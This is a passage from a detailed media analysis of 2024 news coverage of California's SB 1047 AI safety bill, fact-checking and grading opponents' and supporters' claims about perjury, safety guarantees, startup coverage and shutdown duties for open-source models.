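But "divided" also wrongly suggests that companies and investors were split roughly evenly. OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z, Y Combinator and the big trade associations opposed the bill, while Anthropic (cautiously), Musk and some smaller startups supported it. Daily Sabah's *Tech giants clash over California's ambitious AI bill* (2024), a Turkish newspaper's printing of a Reuters explainer, has a headline that implies the giants disagreed with each other, when their dispute was with a state senator. Reuters named no technology giant that supported the bill. The backers it listed were Hinton, Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

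"Divided" describes the researchers better than the companies, since well-known researchers took both sides. Applied to the companies, the word comes close to false balance. The Associated Press was more accurate in July when it wrote that technology companies, including Meta and Google, "fiercely opposed" the bill.

### What both frames left out

Most of the people in these stories worked in technology or politics. Labour groups hardly appeared before September, when the Financial Times mentioned support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, and Context noted that Musk had sided with "powerful labour groups" and the National Organization for Women. The summer stories may have left out some of these endorsements because they had not yet been made.

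Labour leaders criticised the frame itself. In the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, complained that Newsom thought even smart regulation got in the way of going fast. "His favorite word is 'innovation,'" she said. Her unions worried about AI replacing jobs, a concern left out of a debate between innovation and catastrophe prevention.

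Groups working on discrimination had a similar problem. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity, who had helped organise a working group of privacy, labour and human rights organisations, said in a September story on KQED's site that the passage of Wiener's bill was important progress, but that California's AI rules still had "gaping holes" because a separate bill on AI discrimination had failed. Gordon saw Wiener's bill as one of several things the state should be doing, which made her neither a doomer nor an accelerationist, the two types Goldman had found trading memes on social media.

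The press also seldom mentioned the bill's protections for whistleblowers, though The Markup gave them as much prominence as the safety tests. To explain why he cared about them, Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in breach of internal safety rules. He thought the bill, had it been law, would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about this part of the bill in their long letters. Perhaps that is why other outlets gave it little attention, since reporters who organise a story around a dispute write about what the two sides disagree about.

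Goldman and Brice also did not mention CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, although this part of the "safety" bill was meant to promote innovation.

A few writers framed the issue better by asking who should be liable when an AI model does harm. Columbia Journalism Review, summing up the debate in August, cited TechCrunch's description of the bill's purpose (to stop large models from being used for mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks) and then, following the newsletter writer Casey Newton, asked whether to blame the AI or its user. Kelsey Piper of Vox had compared cars, whose makers are liable for defects, with search engines, whose makers are generally not liable for what people do with them. The Chronicle got both sides to argue about the car analogy. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, said that a carmaker is responsible for a seat belt that fails. Anjney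 Midha of a16z replied in effect that the bill would make carmakers responsible for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. From that disagreement, readers can ask how much a model resembles a car and how much modification should shift the blame. The bill had provisions relevant to both questions.

### The industry against the public

In The Nation, Lovely argued that AI's "capitalists" were defending their material interests against civil society groups, workers and the public. The heads of the leading AI companies, he wrote, had said that the technology might kill everyone and that they wanted regulation. But when a state senator proposed safety measures for models larger and more expensive than any in existence, the companies objected that it was too soon, or the wrong level of government, or the wrong bill. In his account, their allies' objections often did not match the text. a16z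 said that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but under the bill "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty. Some critics also had money at stake, he added. Li attacked the bill in a Fortune op-ed that did not mention a16z's investment in her startup.

The argument is most persuasive on cost. A company that can spend $100 million on training one model can afford to test the result. If so, a dispute about power explains the opposition better than "innovation" does. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, framed the dispute as "Who decides?" She said the people then deciding how safe AI should be could "fit in a minivan".

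A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Some of the critics' points held up, and legislators had amended the bill in June partly because of them. The sides also shifted, and were hard to divide into capital and the public. Within about a week of Lovely's article, Anthropic was leaning towards the bill. Reporting for Context in September, Lovely himself described "a deep divide across the tech industry and the political establishment" that had upended the usual coalitions, with Nancy Pelosi allied to Trump-supporting venture capitalists and a billionaire siding with the unions.

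### A panic over imaginary risks

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the danger was fictional. It said a well-funded AI safety movement, driven by a prediction of human extinction, had won over legislators with a one-sided story. According to the magazine, nobody had contradicted that story because mainstream academics and companies had little reason to lobby before there was a bill, but they objected in large numbers once they read it. The magazine wanted the law to target people who misuse AI and leave researchers alone, and it quoted Ng's comparison of AI models to electric motors, which have far more good uses than bad.

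There was evidence for this view in the news pages. The New York Times reported that studies by OpenAI and others over the previous year had found current AI systems not significantly more dangerous than search engines. If that had remained true of larger models, the bill would have prevented very little harm, and even a modest burden would have been hard to justify. This argument is stronger than "regulation stifles innovation" because it doesn't depend on the burden being large.

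Reason did not mention that the bill covered only models bigger than those the studies had tested. It described the duties only as "extensive safety protocols" and "harsh liabilities" and omitted the $100 million threshold, so its readers could not tell that the rules for developers did not apply to researchers on ordinary budgets. The bill's definition of critical harm also did not depend on extinction. Much of Reason's evidence that lawmakers had come to their senses, such as a line in the Republican platform and a congresswoman who used AI to restore her voice, concerned the political mood and not the risks.

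Dean Ball, one of the bill's earliest critics, told Context that the central question was whether AI systems of the near future could cause the disasters that the bill was meant to prevent. If capabilities grew as supporters expected, he added, the need for regulation would become clearer. Context reported in the same story that OpenAI had just given a new model its first "medium" rating for biological weapons risk, meaning that it could give experts meaningful help beyond what they could find on the internet. That rating is evidence against calling such risks "imaginary", although it doesn't settle whether SB 1047 was the right response.

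### How long readers waited to learn what the bill required

Sixteen news stories from June to September allow a rough comparison of national, trade and California outlets. For each story, the count runs from the first paragraph through the one where the outlet first named a specific duty in its own words: testing a model, being able to shut it down, writing a safety plan, undergoing audits or reporting incidents. Headlines, summaries, captions, quotations and general phrases such as "certain rules" don't count.

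| Story | Type of outlet | Date in 2024 | First paragraph naming a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, Nguyễn | National or international | 2 July | 1 |
| Fortune, Goldman | National or international | 15 July | 2 |
| Fortune, Brice | National or international | 26 August | 2 |
| Reuters, in Daily Sabah | National or international | 22 August | 3 |
| Bloomberg, Ghaffary | National or international | 28 August | 3 |
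| Axios | National or international | 26 June | 4 |
| Business Insider | National or international | 27 August | 4 |
| Semafor | National or international | 9 August | 5 |
| Financial Times, in The Irish Times | National or international | 19 September | 10 |
| Axios | National or international | 28 August | Never |
| Context | National or international | September | Never |
| Tech Brew | Trade | 31 July | 2 |
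| KQED | California | Late August | 2 |
| Los Angeles Times | California | 16 August | 4 |
| CalMatters, in The Markup | California | 12 August | 5 |
| San Francisco Chronicle, in GovTech | California | Summer | 7 (6 without its two-sentence opening line) |

The type of outlet made little difference. The median was four paragraphs for the national and international stories and between four and five for the California ones. One trade story is too few to draw conclusions about the trade press, though Gizmodo did include a section headed "What Does SB 1047 Actually Do?"

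The choice of headline seems to have mattered more. The Associated Press, Brice and Ghaffary, whose headlines were about the bill's purpose, first mentioned a duty in their first, second and third paragraphs respectively. Of the three outlets whose headlines were about a divided technology world, Business Insider took four paragraphs to mention one, the Financial Times took ten, and Axios never did. With so few stories, this could be chance. The Financial Times story was also an explainer with subheadings, so readers could skip to the one about the bill's contents.

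The August Axios story is the strangest of the sixteen. It carefully described the amendments to the penalties, the legal standard and the planned state agency, but said almost nothing about what the bill would require of developers beyond that they would have to "comply with certain rules".

Articles that mentioned the bill's requirements near the top did not always describe them fully or correctly. Goldman covers incident reports in her second paragraph but doesn't mention testing or the $100 million threshold until her seventh. Business Insider and Bloomberg both reported that outside parties would test the models, but under the August text, developers would do the testing and auditors would only check compliance.

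## June and July 2024: claims about jail, guarantees of safety and startups

When reporters misdescribed SB 1047 in their own words, they usually got a detail wrong, such as who would test the models. Several outlets also repeated bigger errors that came from the campaign against the bill. In June and July, opponents told founders, lawmakers and the press that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, that they would have to prove a model could never do harm, and that the rules would apply to startups. Anyone could check these claims against the bill's text.

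Two investment firms spread many of these claims. Midha ended his 19 June interview for a16z by asking listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly member and speak up online. The firm also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception*, his joint investigation of a16z with Transformer, that the firm also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

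BNN Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) reported that Lowe's job as Y Combinator's head of public policy included organizing a pressure campaign in California over the bill. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who had followed the issue closely, told the outlet that the campaign was particularly influential.

Wiener answered both firms in a public letter on 1 July. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent him a 14-page rebuttal on 2 August, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. LegiScan lists no versions of the bill between those of 3 July and 19 August, so Ramaswamy was arguing about the 3 July text.

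### Jail for failing to anticipate misuse

By 24 June Y Combinator and roughly 140 AI startups had signed an open letter opposing the bill. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quoted their argument that a penalty of perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The signatories added that no other product in the world was held to such a standard of liability.

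Warnings about jail predated the founders' letter. Dean Ball had written about a felony in February, and From the New World's *Block SB 1047* warned that developers risked "felony perjury" if they applied for an exemption from the bill's main duties. In its introduction to the June interview, a16z made a narrower claim, that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities to this agency could land a developer in jail". NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association, used nearly the same words in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) on 6 August. This claim is close to correct if "misrepresenting" means lying. The founders' letter instead claimed that developers could be jailed for a failure of foresight, which the bill did not make a crime.

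Under the June text, perjury applied to certificates that a company filed with the state every year and when it first released a model. The company had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that its safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them. In the earlier text on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, the chief technology officer or someone more senior signed the annual certificate, so an ordinary programmer would have had nothing to sign.

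To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person willfully stated as true something they knew was false. Suppose a company's tests find that its model gives no useful help with making a pathogen, and an executive signs a certificate on that basis. A year later, someone gets the model to produce dangerous instructions. The executive did not commit perjury, because she believed what she certified. If the tests had shown that the model did help and she had certified the opposite, she could have gone to jail. The case is harder if one engineer warns of a danger and the executive leaves the warning out because she finds it far-fetched. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that she knew the certificate was false, but the executive might well want a lawyer's advice before signing it.

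The letter's sentence about jail for failing to anticipate misuse seems to combine the conduct covered by one part of the bill with the punishment in another. A developer that failed to take adequate precautions against misuse could face a civil suit from the attorney general, with financial penalties. The criminal charge applied to an officer who swore to something false.

In his reply of 1 July, Wiener wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that harms resulting from a model and wrong predictions about its performance were not perjury either. Transformer reported that he called the jail claim "categorically false", "irresponsible" and "a scare tactic". In an interview with Lawfare (2024), he complained that some people at a16z kept telling developers that the bill would send them to prison.

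Ramaswamy conceded most of the legal point. He told Wiener he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", though he thought willfulness a more precise term than intention. He defended the statement that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on startups and their founders, which was not the statement in the founders' letter. It was true for any startup big enough for the bill to cover. But Midha had made a stronger claim in June, when he objected to criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad", which no version of the bill imposed.

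The rest of Ramaswamy's complaint still deserved coverage. An officer would have to swear to judgments about risk, and reasonable people disagree about which dangers to list and how large they are. Ramaswamy expected lawyers to advise clients to list everything, which would make the certificates longer and less informative, and he cited research on financial disclosures. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, had made a similar point to Bloomberg Law on 7 June. He argued that perjury made sense for statements about the past, but doubted that a judge and jury ten years later would read a forecast about a general-purpose technology as he did.

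Part of Lengerich's objection no longer applied within two weeks. He was speaking about the certificate that a developer would sign, before training a model, to claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's rules. The California State Assembly removed that exemption from the bill on 20 June, with Wiener's agreement at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed. Officers would still have had to swear to assessments of future risk, but no longer for a model that did not yet exist.

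Opponents could also cite state documents. According to the official digest of an early version, reproduced by LegiPlex, the bill was "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". From the New World quoted a Senate committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on "increased incarceration costs". Jail was therefore legally possible until Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, but only for people who had knowingly sworn to something false.

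Perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a September commentary that compared opponents' claims with the text. It also reports some critics' warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a company for adversarial purposes. That worry doesn't depend on misreading the bill. A prosecutor can make an honest executive's life miserable with a case that eventually fails, and after a catastrophe the public would put plenty of pressure on prosecutors to bring one.

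Silicon Republic printed the founders' claim about jail without a reply, which earns grade 2. It could not have used Wiener's letter, which came a week later, but his May letter had already explained that the bill's only criminal penalties were for intentional lies to the government. Transformer printed the claim with Wiener's rebuttal (grade 3). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* covered the founders' letter at some length but left out the claim about jail, which was better for its readers.

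Bloomberg Law also gets grade 3, with a reservation. It followed Lengerich's complaint with replies from Wiener and from Ari Kagan, a consultant working with him, but neither reply addressed perjury. Wiener described how few companies the bill would cover. Kagan said that only the attorney general could pursue penalties and would have time only for extraordinarily important cases, which concerns civil enforcement. The exchange did not explain that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, and none of the other June and July stories graded here explained this in the reporter's own voice either, though one sentence would have been enough.

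The claim about jail continued after the clause was removed. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, written for the newsletter From the New World after the August amendments, credited Wiener with no longer "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", though no version of the bill had made publishing a model a crime.

### Proof that a model could never do harm

The claim about guarantees appeared in a news report before a16z made it. On 7 June the Financial Times wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that Californian AI companies would have to "guarantee to a newly created state body" that none of the models they developed would have a hazardous capability. Its examples were help with cyberattacks and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. Ars Technica reprinted the story. *Tech Firms Push Back Against California AI Safety Regulation*, on the entertainment-technology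 news site ETCentric, then quoted the sentence and credited Ars Technica.

The sentence was right about the state body, since the 5 June text still provided for a Frontier Model Division, where developers would have filed their certificates. But "guarantee" was wrong, because the text required "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The sentence was also wrong about what developers had to promise. A company that could not rule out dangerous abilities could still train its model under safeguards, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts had explained in April.

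The Financial Times therefore stated a false claim as fact, which is grade 1, the worst outcome on the scale. The mistake is understandable because an assurance and a guarantee are much the same thing in ordinary English, though they can differ greatly in law. Financial auditors, for example, have long given "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts are free of serious errors, and everybody in the business knows that some audited accounts turn out to be wrong. By the time ETCentric quoted the sentence, it carried the authority of two respected outlets, with no sign that anyone disputed it.

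The newspaper could have been accurate without using more space. GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”* said that companies would have to "provide assurances" against critical harms and that the rules applied only above a certain cost. It left out the word "reasonable", but a reader would not have concluded that the state demanded the impossible.

Twelve days after the Financial Times story, Midha made the claim in its strongest form. He said the bill required a developer to prove that its models "can't possibly be used" to do any of the dangerous things listed, and he asked how anyone could prove a negative. The 5 June text, which was still current, contained the sentence about full certainty. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of organisations and individuals similarly wrote that the limited duty exemption would require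 developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings found the same idea in a letter from Caltech researchers, who called the task "virtually impossible".

The coalition's version is the most defensible of these because it named a specific provision. Under the spring version of the bill, a developer claiming the exemption had to exclude hazardous capabilities, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes others might make to the model after training. That was a very demanding test for a powerful general-purpose model, even with the word "reasonably" in it. But no developer had to claim the exemption, and it was removed from the bill on 20 June.

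Opponents had a second point that the amendments did not remove. The bill did not require certainty, but it gave developers little guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant. Ramaswamy made this criticism in August, writing that the bill gave no guidance on what the phrase meant short of certainty. He quoted the sentence about full and practical certainty, which shows that Midha's June claim was false. The firm had moved from calling the standard impossible to calling it vague, which was a much better complaint.

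Vagueness in a law matters more when the science is unsettled. Brookings, which was otherwise hard on the critics, accepted that developers struggle to discover everything a large language model can do, and that the industry was still working out how to test for it. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same point about safeguards. The bill called for protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks", but leading researchers disagreed about what those would be. The article questioned how a team of developers could work this out and then swear that it had done so.

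Reporters rarely addressed these questions. Silicon Republic accurately described the bill as requiring developers of large "frontier" models to take precautions such as safety testing and safeguards against misuse. It then quoted the founders' complaint that developers "often cannot predict all possible applications of their models", but gave no reply and did not explain how the required precautions would depend on such predictions (grade 2). Transformer came closer to the bill's text when it quoted the ban on releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained. Brookings compared the claim with the statutory wording and reported the result (grade 4), but only on 27 September, more than a month after the phrase had been removed from the bill.

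### Whether the bill reached startups

The argument about startups is harder to judge because it contained several claims, some of them sound. When Ball first made it in February, the bill's performance clause supported him. By June the text had a $100 million threshold, and opponents needed new arguments. Midha predicted that "most startups" would have to relocate to friendlier states or countries. On 2 August, Ramaswamy wrote in a heading that the bill "applies to startups because of its arbitrary and shifting threshold". He also wrote that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

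Fine-tuning is the right thing to argue about, since few startups train large models from scratch and many adapt one that somebody else has released. In a hypothetical case, a large laboratory publishes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing to train, so $1 million buys 10^24 operations. A startup spends $1 million adapting the model to read medical records. A second, richer startup spends $40 million, which buys 4 × 10^25 operations. Some years later, when the price of computing has fallen by four-fifths, another company does as much fine-tuning as the second startup for $8 million. The table shows who would have been responsible, as developer, for each adapted model.

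| Version of the bill | Line for fine-tuning | $1 million (10^24 operations) | $40 million (4 × 10^25 operations) | $8 million, after prices fall (4 × 10^25 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, text of 16 April | None | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| 5 June | Over 25% of the original compute, here 5 × 10^25 | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| 20 June and 3 July | 3 × 10^25 operations | Laboratory | Startup | Startup |
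| Final, late August | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Laboratory | Startup | Laboratory |

A startup with $1 million is never responsible for another developer's model that it alters. In the spring the problem fell on the laboratory, because under the text of 16 May, as Brookings noted, someone could keep altering another developer's model without ever taking over liability for it.

The second column of results is more awkward for the bill's supporters. The 20 June amendment changed the fine-tuning threshold from a share of the original model's compute to a fixed number of operations, which was stricter for any original model above 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A company that could fine-tune such a model freely on 5 June might have had its own safety duties on 20 June, though fine-tuning at that scale would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

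As the last column shows, Ramaswamy's phrase "regardless of training costs" was accurate when he wrote it. On 2 August the bill set a computing threshold for fine-tuning but no dollar threshold, so falling prices could in time have brought cheaper projects under it. Legislators added a $10 million minimum later that month. Brookings listed his sentence among the misrepresentations and said that he had misconstrued the bill's definition of a developer. That criticism is fair of his conclusion but not of this phrase.

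His conclusion does not follow, though. He noticed that the bill set no minimum size for a "covered model derivative", a category that included copies with trivial changes, and inferred that anybody who made such a change was covered. But the duties fell on developers, and a company became the developer of an adapted model only by crossing the fine-tuning threshold. The lack of a minimum size made the laboratory responsible for more copies but added no duties for the startup.

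Ramaswamy also argued that the thresholds would soon cover many more companies. He wrote that three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, while none had sixteen months earlier. But that threshold was for fine-tuned versions of covered models. His three examples (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4) were new models, for which the test was 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs.

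His growth rate is more useful. If the computing used for the largest models grew 4.1-fold a year, as he reported from the research group Epoch AI, then models at a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about twenty months. The bill would have come to cover more companies, starting with those that spent the most, but a new model that cost less than $100 million would have stayed outside it however much computing that money bought. Ramaswamy answered that early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. His evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told businesses in July that the $100 million training cost was the key figure to watch.

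A better objection was that a regulator could change the bill's thresholds. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have reset the computing thresholds, and Ramaswamy complained that the bill put no guardrails on how it did so. The $100 million floor would have limited the effect on new models. Fine-tuning had no such floor in July, so a strict regulator could have lowered the threshold far enough to cover ordinary startups. Nobody could say whether a regulator would want to, but founders who worried about this were right that the bill allowed it.

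The bill could also affect startups indirectly, through the companies whose models they used. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that new companies use frontier models to build their products. A big developer could pass the cost of compliance on to its customers. If it decided that publishing a model was too risky, startups that relied on free models would have to buy access or go without, a fear that Bloomberg Law reported on 7 June. And if the attorney general won an order to shut a model down, as the July text allowed, every business that had built on it would lose it immediately.

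This was the opponents' best argument, and the $100 million threshold did not answer it, though Wiener and his allies kept citing the threshold in reply. He told Bloomberg Law that the bill would affect only the biggest companies and not "any small startups", which was true of legal duties but did not address prices. Ramaswamy gave no estimate of the indirect costs, and the cost of testing a model could easily have been small compared with the cost of building it.

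His argument about liability was stronger. According to his letter, Wiener had claimed that the bill created no new liability for startups, partly because people could already sue developers under existing law. That claim was too strong for any startup above the threshold. Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general could still seek the deletion of a model, or penalties where nobody had been harmed, neither of which is available in an ordinary negligence suit.

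Both investment firms also argued that the bill would protect large technology companies. Midha called it "blatant regulatory capture", because large companies had the lawyers to cope with it. Transformer replied that no big technology company had publicly supported the bill, that all the major AI developers were lobbying against it or belonged to groups that were, and that a16z and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI. This is strong evidence against the idea that the large companies had designed the bill for their own benefit. It doesn't fully refute Midha's point, since a rule that a large company opposes can still hurt its smaller rivals more. But the bill could have had that effect only if it covered the smaller rivals or someone they depended on.

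ITPro covered this poorly. It described a bill that would impose safety testing "on AI models", without saying that size or cost mattered, and reported that more than 140 companies had objected, including firms in healthcare and finance. It summarised their complaints about burdens and thresholds, then added comments from three people in the industry, two critical and one who wanted guardrails that did not impede growth. It included no reply from Wiener and did not mention the $100 million figure. This is grade 2 on the scale, but leaving out the size and cost limits did more damage than the grade suggests, because most readers would assume that a company objecting to a law expects to be subject to it.

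Bloomberg Law gets grade 3 on startups. The two sides answered each other in its 7 June story, but the story did not mention the $100 million test, which had been added to the bill on 5 June. The reporter also described protections for open-source developers as changes that Wiener had promised, when the 5 June text already contained a fine-tuning limit and an exception to the shutdown duty for openly licensed models. The article may have been finished before the new text was available. Tech Brew also gets grade 3, for printing a16z's claim about startups with a reply from Wiener on 31 July. Transformer gets grade 4 because it checked the claim against the $100 million threshold and told readers that the claim failed, although it did not deal with indirect costs.

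The first coverage of a16z's August letter came from a friendly outlet. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) reported on 13 August that Ramaswamy had found Wiener's legal claims inconsistent with "a plain reading" of the bill. On a plain reading, Ramaswamy was right about civil liability and the lack of a dollar threshold for fine-tuning, but wrong about who counted as a developer.

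### The reviews by Brookings and Transformer

Brookings published the most careful check of these claims two days before the veto. Its commentary identified four misrepresentations, three of which were the claims about perjury, certainty and startups. The fourth concerned open-source models and the shutdown duty. The commentary did not recommend signing or vetoing the bill, but advised Newsom to base his decision on its actual text and likely consequences.

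It was still fairly plainly sympathetic to the bill. It regretted that an amendment requested by Anthropic "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill, and it praised the flexibility developers would have in designing their own safety plans. All the errors it examined came from opponents. It also repeated a supporters' error, writing that the bill exempted small startups, small businesses and academics, when the bill exempted nobody by type. It suggested that the false claim about certainty had "likely played a role" in the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. That is plausible, but so is the explanation from Wiener's side that courts already knew how to apply reasonable care.

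Lovely and Transformer were angrier. They accused a16z of "misleading claims and outright lies", beginning with the claim about proving safety. Their article did not formally endorse the bill but clearly supported it, and Lovely had already attacked the industry's opposition in The Nation. They acknowledged that there was a reasonable case against the bill, and named Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee as critics who had argued in good faith.

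They were right on the main point and quoted the bill's text to show it, but some of their other corrections were flawed. They wrote that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance, but the February version required developers seeking to escape most of its duties to "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities. They faulted a16z for mentioning "civil and in some cases criminal liability" without adding that this liability applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. That was true only of criminal liability, and an honest company could still have faced civil penalties for neglecting its safety duties. To rebut a16z's complaint that no experts had helped write the bill, they cited the contribution of Dan Hendrycks, whom they introduced as an accomplished AI researcher. He was also the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm was one of the bill's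 sponsors.

They also argued that falsehoods started by a16z spread through more reputable people. Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress made false claims about the bill, Nancy Pelosi cited both, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members. The citations are real, but they don't establish where the ideas came from. The AI Alliance had objected to the shutdown requirement in May, before a16z's June interview, and the members of Congress could have misread the bill on their own.

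"Lies" is a stronger word than "falsehoods" because a lie, like perjury, requires knowing that the statement is false. Lovely and Transformer's best evidence of such knowledge came from an earlier dispute. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden in an open letter that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim, but months afterwards he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter page. The evidence of knowledge is weaker for SB 1047. Midha misstated the safety standard in June, when the correct wording was in the bill. The firm's chief lawyer had read that wording by August, because he quoted it, and he did not repeat Midha's misstatement.

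## August 2024: the claim that the bill would end open-source AI

Between 6 and 16 August 2024, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, eight House Democrats led by Zoe Lofgren, and a former Speaker of the House came out against SB 1047. Li and Lofgren both warned that the bill's "kill switch" would wreck open-source AI. That warning had real support in the spring text, very little in the text that was current when they wrote, and none in the version that reached the governor. Their objection to the bill's liability rules was much harder to answer.

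### Why a shutdown duty could stop a release

Once a company publishes an open-weight model's parameters, it doesn't know who has copies and cannot shut them down. If the law requires the company to be able to shut down every copy, it can comply only by never publishing the parameters. This reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the law covering every copy.

Li (2024) wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that developers would hesitate to build on programs they had downloaded if they feared that somebody would delete them. Lofgren made the same argument in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing that no entrepreneur would want to build on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time".

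An ordinary file of model parameters contains nothing that lets its publisher switch off someone else's copy. The fear that publishers could shut down open models therefore makes sense only under a much stranger law than SB 1047, one that forced companies to build in a remote switch users could not remove. The fear does apply to models that companies run on their own servers and rent out, but customers can already lose access to those, and many startups build on them anyway.

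Brookings attributed the first argument to Li in its September review of opponents' claims, although her article made only the second.

### Which copies the duty covered

Suppose a laboratory publishes a covered model under an ordinary open licence. A university runs an unchanged copy on its own machines, and a startup cheaply modifies another copy and runs it in a large commercial data centre. The table shows which copies the bill would have required the laboratory to be able to shut down.

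| Version of the bill | Laboratory's own copy | University's copy | Startup's modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Yes | Unclear, arguably yes | Unclear, arguably yes |
| 5 June | Yes | No | No, because of the exception for open licences |
| 20 June and 3 July | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Final, late August | Yes | No | No |

The 5 June definition covered copies on machines belonging to the original developer or to the operator of a large computing cluster. It would therefore have covered the startup's copy if the bill had not exempted models under licences that were not individually negotiated. The California Chamber of Commerce complained, reasonably, that this exemption was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", as the clause was full of negatives.

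On 20 June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the bill's definition of a shutdown with a list of three things a developer must be able to stop: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Its analysts explained that a company could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, rather than into the model itself. A laboratory that could turn off its own servers would comply, so downloaded programs would not need to contain an off switch.

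The second item still lacked the words "controlled by a developer", and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz relied on this omission in his letter to Wiener on 2 August. He argued that the duty applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it, but to derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

That reading is possible but strained. The bill classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the university's copy was a derivative that the laboratory did not control. If "a covered model" also included that copy, the limit on derivatives would have had no effect for unmodified copies. The committee's paper also shows what legislators intended, and Ramaswamy himself wrote in the same letter that courts consider context, purpose and legislative history when a law's words are unclear. Still, a cautious lawyer could not have told Meta that the question was settled.

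Ramaswamy also said that developers would have to install a kill switch in every model, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. But coverage depended on the amount of computing power and its price at the start of training, which a company about to spend $100 million would usually have budgeted for. His other complaint was that hackers could exploit the switch like a back door in encryption. That would be a serious problem if the switch were inside the model, but much less of one if a laboratory were turning off its own machines.

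The bill's final text added the missing words. Brookings fairly called Li's claim "more ambiguous" than the other claims it checked. Brookings was less careful when it wrote that versions before 20 June had "unambiguously" required developer control, since the February definition referred only to "a person".

### Liability for copies that others modify

If a criminal downloaded the laboratory's model, removed its safeguards and used it in an attack, the laboratory could not shut that copy down, and the bill would not require it to. But the bill did require the laboratory to guard against critical harm from derivatives, including copies that other people had modified cheaply. The attorney general could sue if it neglected that duty. Brookings cited an estimate that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Before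 publishing a very capable model, a company would therefore have to consider what harm the most malicious users could do with it.

Lofgren wrote that small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies give them away, and that if the bill made the original developer liable for misuse, the "natural response" would be to stop releasing them. In practice, this prediction was mostly about Meta, the best-known big company that gives its models away.

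Li's warning that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI depends largely on the same prediction. Li acknowledged that academic models were below the bill's threshold, so for the time being the bill could hurt her students mainly by reducing the supply of models from companies. She was right that it would have covered a publicly funded model if one became expensive enough. But she described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, while the July text required both for a newly trained model.

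Trade groups overstated developers' liability under the bill. In September, the trade association CCIA (2024) published a coalition's request for a veto. The coalition described a third party fine-tuning a model on data about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said the bill required the original developer to make "guarantees" about such third parties, and compared this to holding an engine's designer "automatically liable" for a dangerous car. The final text required reasonable care, not guarantees, and did not impose automatic liability. It also excluded harms to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. The coalition still objected to "Kill Switch Requirements" after legislators had settled which copies of a model they covered.

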